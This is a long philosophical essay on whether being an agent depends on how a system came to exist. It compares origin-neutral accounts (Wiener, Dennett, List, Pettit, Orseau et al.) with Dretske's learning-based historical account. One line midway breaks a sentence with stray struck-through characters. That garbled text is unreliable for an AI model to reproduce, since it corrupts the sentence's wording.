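# Whether the concept of agency depends on how an agent came to exist

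## What it means for agency to depend on origin

An agent, roughly, is something that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the familiar case, but philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists also apply the word to things that came about in very different ways. A honeybee leaves the hive, searches for flowers and carries nectar home. A household robot finds socks on the floor and puts them in a basket. A computer program learns to play an Atari video game, starting with random moves and eventually playing as well as a person. A company responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own prices. In a thought experiment that philosophers have argued over since the 1980s, a freak accident in a swamp creates an exact physical duplicate of a living adult, called Swampman, which gets up and walks home.

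All five behave as if they were pursuing a goal. Natural selection shaped the bee, engineers designed the robot, a training procedure gave the program its skill, and people set up the company and run it. Nothing shaped the duplicate. "Origin" here covers selection, learning, design, training, organisation by members, and chance. The question is whether a thing's origin bears on whether it is an agent, or only on what kind of agent it is and how anyone could tell that it is one.

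### Minimal and responsible agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act, which leaves open what counts as acting. In the loosest sense, anything that causes a change acts, as acid does on metal, so agency is everywhere. In the sense most common in philosophy, which owes its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that acts intentionally, and usually for reasons. Davidson thought that the beliefs and desires needed for intentional action require language, which would rule out every animal except humans.

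A workable definition between the two is that an agent is a system that pursues goals in light of how it registers its surroundings, whether by seeing, taking a sensor reading, or receiving last month's sales figures. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* gives two marks of pursuing a goal. One is persistence, or holding course towards an end when something disturbs the system, and the other is plasticity, or changing course when circumstances call for it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps, while a glacier makes no such adjustments. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes the related point that a glacier interacts with its environment but cannot do well or badly, because there is nothing it is supposed to achieve. Being able to do well or badly is not enough for agency, since a heart can pump well or badly and is not an agent.

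Minimal agency is the least a thing must have to be an agent at all, which doesn't include reflection, language or moral understanding. Butlin uses the phrase this way, leaving open where the line between agents and everything else falls. Other writers use it for their own view of where the line falls, which causes some confusion. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, count metabolism as a requirement, so bacteria have minimal agency and no existing machine does. The philosopher Jeff Sebo requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and a degree of adaptive autonomy. He presented this view in May 2026 at a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, which Facal (2026) records in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

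Sebo's scheme has two further levels. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mostly with adult humans, adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Responsible agency, the kind that makes praise and blame fitting, belongs somewhere among these higher levels. A bee can sting to defend its hive without being to blame for it.

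The two kinds of agency need separate treatment because origin might matter to only one of them. Suppose a manipulator secretly implants new values in someone overnight, and the victim acts on them the next day. The victim is clearly doing things, with goals and in response to circumstances. Whether the victim deserves blame is much less clear, because of how the victim acquired those values.

### Three ways to depend on the past

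"Agency depends on where a thing came from" can mean at least three different things, and people slide between them without noticing.

The claim that agency depends on origin can be constitutive, causal or evidential. On the constitutive reading, having a certain kind of past is part of what it is to be an agent, so a thing without that past is not an agent, however it behaves. On the causal reading, processes such as natural selection, learning and design produce the features that make something an agent, and those features would rarely arise without such processes. On the evidential reading, knowing how a thing came about helps an observer judge whether it has those features.

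Immunity to measles depends on a person's past causally and evidentially, but not constitutively. People become immune by having the disease or the vaccine, and a vaccination record is good enough evidence of immunity that a nurse will usually check it instead of testing the patient's blood. But immunity consists in what the immune system can do now. If by some fluke a person who had never been exposed to the virus or the vaccine had the right antibodies and memory cells, that person would be immune. Having been vaccinated, by contrast, does depend constitutively on the past, because someone who never received the vaccine has not been vaccinated, whatever is in their blood. The dispute about agency is over whether being an agent is more like being immune or more like having been vaccinated.

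Philosophers have drawn the same distinction in debates about personal autonomy. Feminist critics objected that traditional theories of autonomy neglect how much people owe to their relationships with others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andrea Westlund pointed out that most traditional theories can grant that relationships are causally necessary for becoming and staying autonomous. Autonomy is relational in the stronger sense only if relationships are part of what autonomy is.

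It is just as easy to make this mistake about origin. Every agent anyone has met either evolved or owes its existence to something that did. It does not follow that an agent must have such a history, just as the history of medicine does not show that immunity must come from a virus or an injection. According to Facal, participants at the IVADO symposium wondered whether developmental and evolutionary histories shape agency. Almost anyone could answer yes, because "shape" can mean "cause", and few people dispute the causal claim.

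An account of agency is historical if it accepts the constitutive claim and origin-neutral if it rejects it. Butlin's account is historical. He holds that whether something is an agent "depends on its history, not just on its current dispositions", and that this history must include a particular kind of learning. Other historical accounts require natural selection or a past of self-production. On an origin-neutral account, two systems that are alike now are either both agents or both not, whatever their pasts. Someone who holds such an account can still agree that evolution explains why agents exist and that a thing's history is worth checking.

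### Behaviour, organisation and the duplicate test

A definition of agency can refer to a system's outward behaviour, its present organisation (how its parts work together now), or its past. Most public argument about whether machines are agents concerns behaviour and organisation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is appropriate when the description predicts what the system does. Realists reply that the system must have the right internal states. Facal reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took a firm realist position at the IVADO symposium. She argued that large language models reproduce statistical patterns in text, and that behaving like an agent does not prove that a system has the capacities that make agency possible.

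Taking a side in the debate over how much an agent's inner workings matter doesn't commit a theorist to any claim about the agent's past. A theorist can set very strict requirements for those workings and still be origin-neutral, as long as the requirements concern only how the agent works now.

An example from Butlin shows why the aspects need separating. One program learns a game by trial and reward. Engineers then train a second program to make the same moves by showing it situations paired with the first program's choices. Butlin counts the first program as an agent but not the second, because they learned differently. But two networks that make the same moves may still differ internally, so a critic who thinks only present organisation matters could accept Butlin's verdict and explain it by an internal difference instead of the difference in learning.

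The remedy is to compare two systems that match in present organisation as well as outward behaviour but have different pasts, and ask whether that difference affects which of them count as agents. For example, two tidying robots might have identical circuits and settings. One acquired its settings through months of practice, with a reward for each sock it put in the basket. An engineer who had never seen the trained robot typed the same numbers into the other by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Both now pick up socks in the same way and through the same internal steps. An account of agency is historical if it counts only the practised robot as an agent. It is origin-neutral if it gives both robots the same status and would do so for any such pair. On an origin-neutral account, the past can matter to agency only as a cause or as evidence.

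The settings in that story have to match by luck. If the engineer had copied them across, a defender of a historical account could answer that the second robot inherits the first one's past, because the first robot's practice still explains why the settings are what they are. When the match is due to chance, that practice explains nothing about the second robot, which is why philosophers accept examples as far-fetched as a man assembled in a swamp.

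The method borrows from an old distinction in metaphysics between intrinsic properties, which a thing has because of how it is in itself, and extrinsic properties, which it has partly because of something else. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), observed that any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties. By this test, mass is intrinsic and being an uncle is not. The entry's most familiar example is Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment Socrates died, though nothing in her had to change. A perfect duplicate of Xanthippe made that afternoon would have her mass and her memories, or what feel like memories, but would not be a widow.

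Duplicates can also differ because of their present surroundings. The same body, for example, weighs less on the Moon. A test of whether history matters therefore has to keep the surroundings the same, or their effect could be mistaken for an effect of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes arguments that vary the surroundings instead. They place physically identical individuals in different physical or social environments and conclude that some of their thoughts differ.

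A definition of agency can depend on origin without mentioning it. Suppose a definition requires beliefs, and having a belief about anything requires some past contact with the world. A duplicate with no past would then have no beliefs, and so would not be an agent. One therefore has to run the test on the whole account, including any theory of belief it relies on, and not just on the definition.

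The test cannot show which verdict is right. Butlin accepts that a chance replica of a person would not immediately be an agent, but many philosophers consider this result a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

### Why the definition matters

Some definitions of agency settle whether machines or companies qualify before anyone has examined one. Fulda grants that guided missiles and thermostats are purposive systems, but holds that their goals are derivative because they come from designers. In Fulda's view, only naturally occurring purposive systems have goals of their own, and only they qualify as agents. Fulda is trying to explain organisms, and the restriction does little harm there, but in an argument about robots or firms it would exclude them by stipulation. There may be good reasons to think that designed things have no goals of their own, but anyone who excludes robots or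 firms on that ground needs to give those reasons.

A permissive definition has the opposite problem, because it counts too many things as agents. A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature of the room and switches on the heating when the room gets cold. If an agent only has to register its surroundings and act to bring about a result, a thermostat is an agent. Butlin finds this conclusion unappealing, as most people would, and no more appealing when applied to the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

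Getting this wrong in either direction causes problems, and speakers at the IVADO symposium worried about both. According to Facal's summary, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre warned that calling AI systems agents can muddle people's thinking about trust, responsibility and moral standing. Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who also owe much of what they are to biology, upbringing and other outside influences. For a company, part of what is at stake is whether the company itself can be held to account as a group agent, or only the people who work there.

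Sebo also advised asking which specific capacities matter for the moral or conceptual problem at hand, instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. That is sensible advice, but the question about origin still arises for each capacity. One can ask, for example, whether having a goal or a belief requires a certain past.

A theorist's account of agency also depends heavily on which example it starts from. The philosopher and economist Don Ross writes in *The Economic Agent* (2012) that the Western tradition from Aristotle to Kant treats a single person pursuing goals over an adult life as the standard agent. Ross thinks this is the wrong place to begin. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he proposed that the typical agents are simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, and that people are agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are.

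The reasoning comes from economics, where an agent is defined mathematically as anything whose behaviour fits a few rules of consistency. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. Ross explained in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (2006) that an insect suits this treatment because it does not appear to reverse its preferences over its lifetime, so one insect corresponds fairly neatly to one agent. People do reverse their preferences, and by this definition a person who does so becomes a new agent. A whole human life is therefore more like a country passing through a series of governments than like an insect. An agent does not need a brain either, and Ross calls starfish, which have none, "perfectly respectable agents".

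Ross says explicitly that the economic agent is a theoretical construction for building models, so it would be rash to derive a complete theory of agency from it. Still, the choice of example affects which features seem essential to agency. A tidying robot seems to lack nearly everything that matters when compared with a reflective adult, but much less when compared with a beetle. However, beetles evolved just as people did, so using a beetle instead of a person as the standard case does not settle whether having evolved is part of what makes either an agent.

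## Definitions of agency that ignore how the agent came about

Several of the best-known definitions of agency are based on how a system corrects its course, how well an observer can predict it by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, or its internal states. None of these definitions includes anything about the system's past.

### Feedback towards a goal

The oldest of these definitions came from work during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that keep reducing the difference between the current state and an intended one.

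*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purposeful behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs, deliberately leaving out its inner structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown ball does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour also needs negative feedback, in which the remaining distance to the goal controls what the object does next and restrains movements that would overshoot.

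Rosenblueth and colleagues' requirement that purposeful behavior depend on signals from the goal needs a charitable reading. They class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct it on the way. They seem to mean that some signal must come from the goal at some time, even if only before the movement starts.

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify machines in a way that makes a designer with a purpose neither sufficient nor necessary for purposeful behaviour. Someone designed the clock for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition, so its behaviour is orderly but not purposeful. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right, and so are cats and amoebas, which have no designer. The same analysis covers machines and organisms. A machine that chases a moving light with badly damped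 feedback swings further and further to each side until it misses, and a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water spills it in much the same way. They remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, "whether it be born of still another cat or synthesized in a laboratory".

Strictly, this defines purposeful behaviour and not agency. If whatever behaves purposefully is an agent, then thermostats are agents. The definition also has a gap, because feedback has to come from something. Someone who searches the kitchen for milk that ran out yesterday is pursuing a goal, but there is no milk for feedback to come from. Their belief that there is some milk left guides the search.

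### Prediction by belief and goal

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do its job, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" an intentional system, and he holds that being a believer is nothing more than being such a system.

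For Dennett, ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing has to add predictive power, or else everything would count as an agent. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But this ascription adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only method of prediction that works in practice.

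Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with another objection, this one to the words "in practice". Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone, so people would not be believers to them, just as a thermostat is not a believer to an engineer. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares could have placed it through countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market would have responded in the same way. An observer can see what those movements have in common only by adopting the intentional stance. Observers can choose whether to adopt it, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact.

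Dennett's definition is origin-neutral because it depends on how predictable a system is, and that depends on what the system does and would do. An observer considers the system's past only when applying the definition. Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that a system believes the relevant truths its experience so far has made available, and he treats organisms as designed systems, with evolution as the designer. But these are guides to working out what a system believes, and a system that behaved just as predictably without that experience would still meet the definition.

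Dennett also argues that the test is less shallow than it sounds, because passing it in a wide range of situations takes a particular sort of inner organisation. With different attachments, a simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its states to heat. If engineers gave it eyes that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, its insides would have to become far more complicated, and it would be much harder to use for anything else.

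In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave another reason to take goals seriously. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, which only the goal unites. A plain thermostat does badly by this standard because one mechanism explains everything it does.

### Beliefs, desires and a capacity to act

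In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List treats predictability as a sign of agency, not as its definition. His definition, which builds on joint work with fellow philosopher Philip Pettit, has three conditions. An agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to interact with its environment on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. For example, List believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen.

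*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) illustrates the simplest case with a robot from the same joint work, whose only goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. The robot scans the table, and when it detects a bottle on its side, it has to allow for the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction before it can roll up to it, grip it and lift it. It can fail because bad lighting misleads it about where the bottle is, or because it locates the bottle correctly but knocks it off the edge.

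Pettit contrasts the robot, which can only stand bottles up, with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun. The sunflower adjusts only to the sun's changing angle, and Pettit requires an agent to pursue its goal across more significant variations than that. He leaves it to intuition how significant they have to be, and the robot does not clearly handle much more significant variations than the sunflower does.

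List says explicitly that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and that an AI system above a certain threshold of autonomy is an agent distinct from its designers, however it came into existence. Some AI systems might even evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer. List compares designers to parents, who do a great deal to make someone the person they are, although the grown child is still a separate agent. The comparison shows that having makers does not make a system's agency theirs, but it does not show that origin is irrelevant to agency. People have histories too, so someone who thinks that agents need a history can accept everything List says about parents.

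### Scoring agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions, watches what the system does, and uses Bayes' rule to shift the odds toward the description that made that behavior more probable.

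Suppose something makes ten moves on a grid, with four options each time. Each move it made had a probability of 0.9 if it is heading for a charging point and nearly always takes the best step, and 0.25 if it moves at random. Each move therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and ten moves multiply them by 3.6 to the tenth power, or about 366,000. An observer who began with even odds is now more than 99.999 per cent sure that the goal is the better description.

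This definition does not depend on how the agent came about. The observer needs only the moves and the probabilities, which would be the same for a beetle, a trained robot, or a robot whose settings an engineer had typed in by luck.

But the calculation shows only that the goal explains the moves better than chance does, and there may be other explanations. Suppose the route to the charging point runs along a wall, and a fixed reflex, "go straight on, and turn right at a wall", also gives each of the ten moves a probability of 0.9. Then the moves alone don't favour either the goal or the reflex, but the number of candidates the observer considered can. Say there were four possible goals and 1,000 possible reflexes, the two groups were equally likely overall, the candidates within each group were equally likely, and only one of each fits the moves. The goal is then 250 times as probable as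 the reflex, because with so many reflexes to choose from, it is less surprising that one fits.

Orseau and colleagues ran experiments with a triangle on a grid, where four coloured balloons were its possible goals. Their devices react to what is directly ahead and to their own last move, which allows about 100 trillion different reflex rules. One triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and another turned whenever it met a wall. Both scored as devices, although an onlooker might say that the second wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon scored as an agent, and another did too, although it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

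When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, it counted as an agent only if the observer's model of agents allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise, the device description fit its movement better. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence on the observer, and present their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

The method doesn't require the system to plan either. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

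### Every behaviour fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a result that poses a problem for purely behavioural tests. They represent a system only by its policy, the rule for what it would do after any sequence of inputs. They then pair the policy with an imagined environment, including a signal for success, that represents what the system supposedly believes and wants. If no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, an observer can consistently treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

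Every system has some interpretation of this kind. The interpretation may be trivial, because in an environment where every policy succeeds, every policy is equally good. For a deterministic system, which always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, there is also an environment in which its policy is the only best one, because any departure from that policy would permanently destroy its chance of success. A lectern, for example, could be interpreted as staying still because it believes that moving would end its chance of success.

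McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that agents can be identified by special features of their behaviour. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) contrast their approach with that of Orseau and colleagues and doubt that anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

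 less clear that the theorem defeats the scoring method. Orseau and colleagues ask which description does better, and a goal that merely restates the behaviour move by move is a poor description. They had met a version of the problem themselves. Under one way of setting the starting probabilities, everything may come out looking like an agent, and they suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals twice as heavily. McGregor and colleagues, for their part, admit that they have no way yet to rank one interpretation above another. The theorem rules out "it behaves as if it had some goal" as a definition of agency, but leaves room for "a goal explains it better than anything else does".

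The framework also makes origin-neutrality precise, because a policy covers only what a system does from now on. The practised tidying robot and the one with the lucky settings have the same policy, so every interpretation that fits one fits the other. This is not evidence that origin is irrelevant to agency, because McGregor and colleagues left the past out of the framework from the start. They also take no position on whether a true agent must meet further conditions.

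### The argument that origin is idle

An argument for neutrality lies behind most of these definitions, though their defenders seldom spell it out:

1. People ascribe agency to a system in order to explain and predict its behaviour.
2. These explanations work equally well for evolved systems and built ones.
3. Whatever makes no difference to the explanations has no place in the definition of agency.
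4. So origin has no place in the definition.

List defends something close to the first premise. He argues that if scientists cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, they are provisionally justified in thinking that it really has the property, as they are with gravity. But when we explain behaviour by goals, we also distinguish success from failure. When Pettit's robot knocks a bottle to the floor, the natural explanation is that it was trying to stand the bottle up and failed. One could also say that it wanted the bottle on the floor and succeeded. A defender of neutrality can reply that the first explanation fits the robot's behaviour with all the other bottles.

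That reply works only for a system that usually succeeds. Suppose a factory fits a robot's sensor backwards, so the robot knocks over every bottle it touches. Its designers would say it keeps failing, but the simplest account of its behaviour is that it is good at knocking bottles over. We may well need to know the robot's history to say which goal it has. But the robot is an agent on both accounts, so the case leaves open whether agency itself depends on history.

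The second premise is trivially true of exact duplicates, since two systems with the same policy are equally predictable. For real systems it is an empirical claim that has held up well so far. List points out that economists use the same theories of rational choice to model firms as behavioural ecologists use to model animals. However, Dennett recalls an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Such explanations succeed to different degrees, and a small degree of success does not make something an agent.

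The third premise is the weakest. Two people can be equally immune to measles although only one has been vaccinated, and the argument succeeds only if agency is like immunity rather than like having been vaccinated, which is a fact about a person's past. That is plausible, because much of the concept's use is in explaining behaviour, but defenders of historical accounts deny it. The argument doesn't prove them wrong, but they have to say what else the concept is for.

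### The rock, the marionette and the look-up table

A rock that rolls into a drainpipe and blocks it is not an agent under any of the three definitions, even if rising pressure wedges it in more tightly, which looks a little like persistence. The rock gets no signals from a goal, we can already predict what it will do from its weight and shape, and it has no states that represent the water. If a plumber had put in a plug of the same shape and weight, its origin would give it a function that the rock lacks, but it would not be an agent either.

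The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a harder case, a marionette that looks and behaves like a human being but whose movements are directed by radio from a controller on Mars. An observer who didn't know about the radio link could predict the marionette's behavior very well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Similarly, the experimenter could make the triangle in Orseau and colleagues' experiments follow any sequence of moves, and the calculation scored only its path.

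The natural response is that the observer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. If there is an agent, it is either the controller or the whole system of controller, radio link and body. The case is a problem for anyone who looks only at a body's inputs and outputs, but not for neutrality, because where the control happens is a fact about the present.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a machine that holds typed conversations without anyone controlling it remotely. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line, continuing this way until the hour is up. The list would have more entries than there are particles in the universe, but Block's argument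 only requires the machine to be logically possible. Although the machine can reply sensibly to anything, Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that a similar table of responses to sensory inputs could run a robot that behaved as intelligently as a person in every situation.

Block's machine is meant as an objection about intelligence, but it is just as much a problem for Dennett's account of belief. Dennett can reply that no real system could pass his test that way, which is probably true but doesn't answer an objection about what the concept means. List has a better reply, because he can accept that the machine is easy to interpret as an agent and still deny that it has the internal states agency requires.

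Block judges the machine by the processes inside it that produce its replies, though some of his remarks sound historical. He says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers, and that a notion of intelligent behaviour must be "partly etiological", which means it must take account of the behaviour's causes. The causes he has in mind are those internal processes. He allows that a machine that people designed to learn and solve problems could have intelligence of its own. He also notes that it is logically possible for the conversations to come into existence without any programmers, and he doesn't think this would make the machine intelligent, so his verdict doesn't depend on the programmers.

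### Organised within itself

Pettit answers such cases by requiring that an agent have a lasting organisation of its own. He describes an organism as a network of cells that is "organized within itself" so that it reliably updates its attitudes as new inputs arrive. He adds that a group agent's attitudes and habits of inference must be connected, so that a change in one can lead to changes in others. The rock has no such organisation, and the organisation behind the marionette's behaviour is on Mars. The look-up table has a structure of its own, but someone could alter one stored reply without changing any other, so the table contains nothing like an inference.

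This condition concerns how a system is organised now, so a system could meet it by luck. However, Pettit writes that agents typically pursue their goals because they "have been selected or designed" to do so.

 "Typically" makes this a causal claim about how agents usually arise, and Pettit doesn't make it part of the definition.

The demand that the organisation should last does not require it to have a past. Pettit says that a group can qualify as an agent even if it does not survive long enough to update its attitudes once, as long as it would update them in a range of possible situations. A company that dissolved an hour after its founding could meet that condition, and so could a robot that came together by accident a second ago.

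History is more likely to enter such a definition through a qualification. Pettit's robot misjudges bottles in bad light and sometimes knocks them off the table, so he requires an agent to be reliable only when circumstances are normal "by independent criteria". If normal circumstances are the ones in which the system does well, the condition is empty, because any system is reliable in the circumstances where it does well. If they are the most common ones for the system, a robot would stop being an agent when its owner moved it to a darker kitchen. The obvious remaining option is to define them as the circumstances the system was designed for, or those in which it evolved or learned to do what it does, but this makes agency depend on the past.

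## The argument that agents must have learned what they do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, and a heart that thumps loudly but moves no blood is malfunctioning. According to the selected-effects theory of function, which Butlin describes as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, pumping is the heart's function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why hearts exist today. The noise made no difference to how many offspring they left. A part's selected-effects function is the effect of earlier parts of its kind that explains why such parts still exist.

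This kind of function could provide the independent standard that Pettit's definition of an agent needed, because it does not depend on how often the part succeeds now. For example, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, even though very few do.

The theory needs limits. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that can create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both processes keep whatever has the right effects and can build up complicated abilities that reliably produce a result. If a rat keeps pressing a lever because pressing has brought food, then getting food is the habit's function.

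Hearts have functions but are not agents, so anyone who bases agency on history has to say which kind of history makes something an agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that it is a history of learning.

### Dretske's theory

Dretske worked out his theory between 1985 and 1999, most fully in the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He held that an action is behaviour that thought governs. As Butlin sets out the theory, something a system does is an action only if three conditions hold:

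1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

An agent is a system that performs actions, and a piece of behaviour is an action only if an internal state caused it through a connection that learning set up.

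Suppose a bird has never eaten a red pellet. Its visual system goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, but at first this state has no special effect on what the bird does. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at a red pellet, which tastes good. After this happens several times, the visual state starts to cause pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking during it would not have reliably brought food, and the connection between the state and pecking would not have formed. So the connection exists partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

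From then on, in Dretske's view, the state's function is to indicate red pellets, and he is willing to call the state a belief that there is a red pellet ahead. The bird can now also be wrong. If a red bead puts the bird into the same state, it pecks at something inedible because the state has failed to perform its function.

Dretske cares how the connection formed because he distinguishes two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a friend's garage door, which opens automatically as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. But someone might also want to know why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog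 out in warm weather. Dretske calls this the structuring cause, because it explains why the system has the structure it has.

Neuroscience can in principle describe everything that triggers an animal's movement, from the light on the retina to the contraction of the muscles, without mentioning what any state is about. Dretske thinks meaning helps explain why those nerves control those muscles. Lockery and Stich describe a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state in the rat that indicates that the light is on gradually gains control of the paw. It gains control because it indicates this, since pressing the lever at other times brought no food.

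This makes Dretske's theory historical. Of the two tidying robots with identical settings, only the one that practised can meet his conditions, because an engineer typed in the other's settings by luck. Swampman also fails to meet them, at least until he has learned something.

### Instincts and thermostats

The learning condition lets Dretske deny that a thermostat or a scarlet gilia is an agent, since neither has learned anything. An engineer fixed the link between the thermostat's internal state and the heating, and evolution fixed the link between whatever state in the plant tracks the season and the colour of its flowers.

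The requirement also excludes a great deal of animal behaviour. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, discusses Dretske's example of the noctuid moth, which flies away when it hears the high-pitched calls of bats. Dretske grants that the moth's detector represents the sound, but holds that it works like a switch, so what it represents does not help explain why the moth flies away. Blowflies are just as rigid and will drink sugar water again after it has made them ill, whereas a blue jay that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly leaves monarchs alone. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything. Dretske accepts that such behaviour is not action, because he thinks reasons explain only what an individual has come to do during its own lifetime.

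For Dretske, then, agency depends on learning, not on whether something evolved or was built. A robot that learned to tidy by practising has a better claim to be an agent than a moth escaping from a bat. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) make a similar distinction among living things in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They hold that an agent's actions must relate to what it has individually experienced and learned. Single-celled organisms don't meet this requirement because their reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are.

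Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin is understandably surprised by this, given that Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier.

The requirement excludes organisms that do not learn, but plants may not be among them. Segundo Ortin and Calvo, in *Are Plants Cognitive*, argue from evidence about learning and memory that plants may be genuine cognitive agents. If they are right about the learning, Dretske would have to treat some plant behaviour as a candidate for action. The gilia's change of colour would still not be an action unless the individual plant had learned to change colour.

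### Why evolution and design are not enough

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that evolution or design could establish the same link. A moth's ears control its wings because, in its ancestors, ears of that kind indicated bats. This explanation has the same form as the one for the rat and the lever, except that the trial and error took place over many generations. If trial and error gives the rat's wiring a meaning that helps explain what the rat does, it is hard to see why it should not do the same for the moth's.

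One argument for the learning requirement is that thermostats and gilia plants would be agents without it. Butlin calls this simple but unsatisfying. Dretske does need some further condition, but one about complexity or flexibility might exclude the thermostat just as well.

Butlin also mentions a better answer, which borrows a notion of autonomy from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. An autonomous system is partly independent of what its designers knew, or more generally of the information that went into its initial form. On this view, learning matters because it gives an individual this independence, which one that runs entirely on instinct lacks. But Dennett could ask why an agent has to be independent of its starting information, and Butlin admits that a full defence of the requirement would need more. He grants the requirement to Dretske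 for the sake of argument.

Dretske's own answer was that natural selection explains facts about populations, not individuals. In a comparison of his that Young retells, I make friends only with people who drink martinis. My choosiness explains why all my friends drink martinis, but not why my friend Rob does. Similarly, bats ate the moths with poor hearing, which explains why the moths alive today hear well, but not why a particular moth is wired as it is. Learning does explain why a particular rat is wired as it is.

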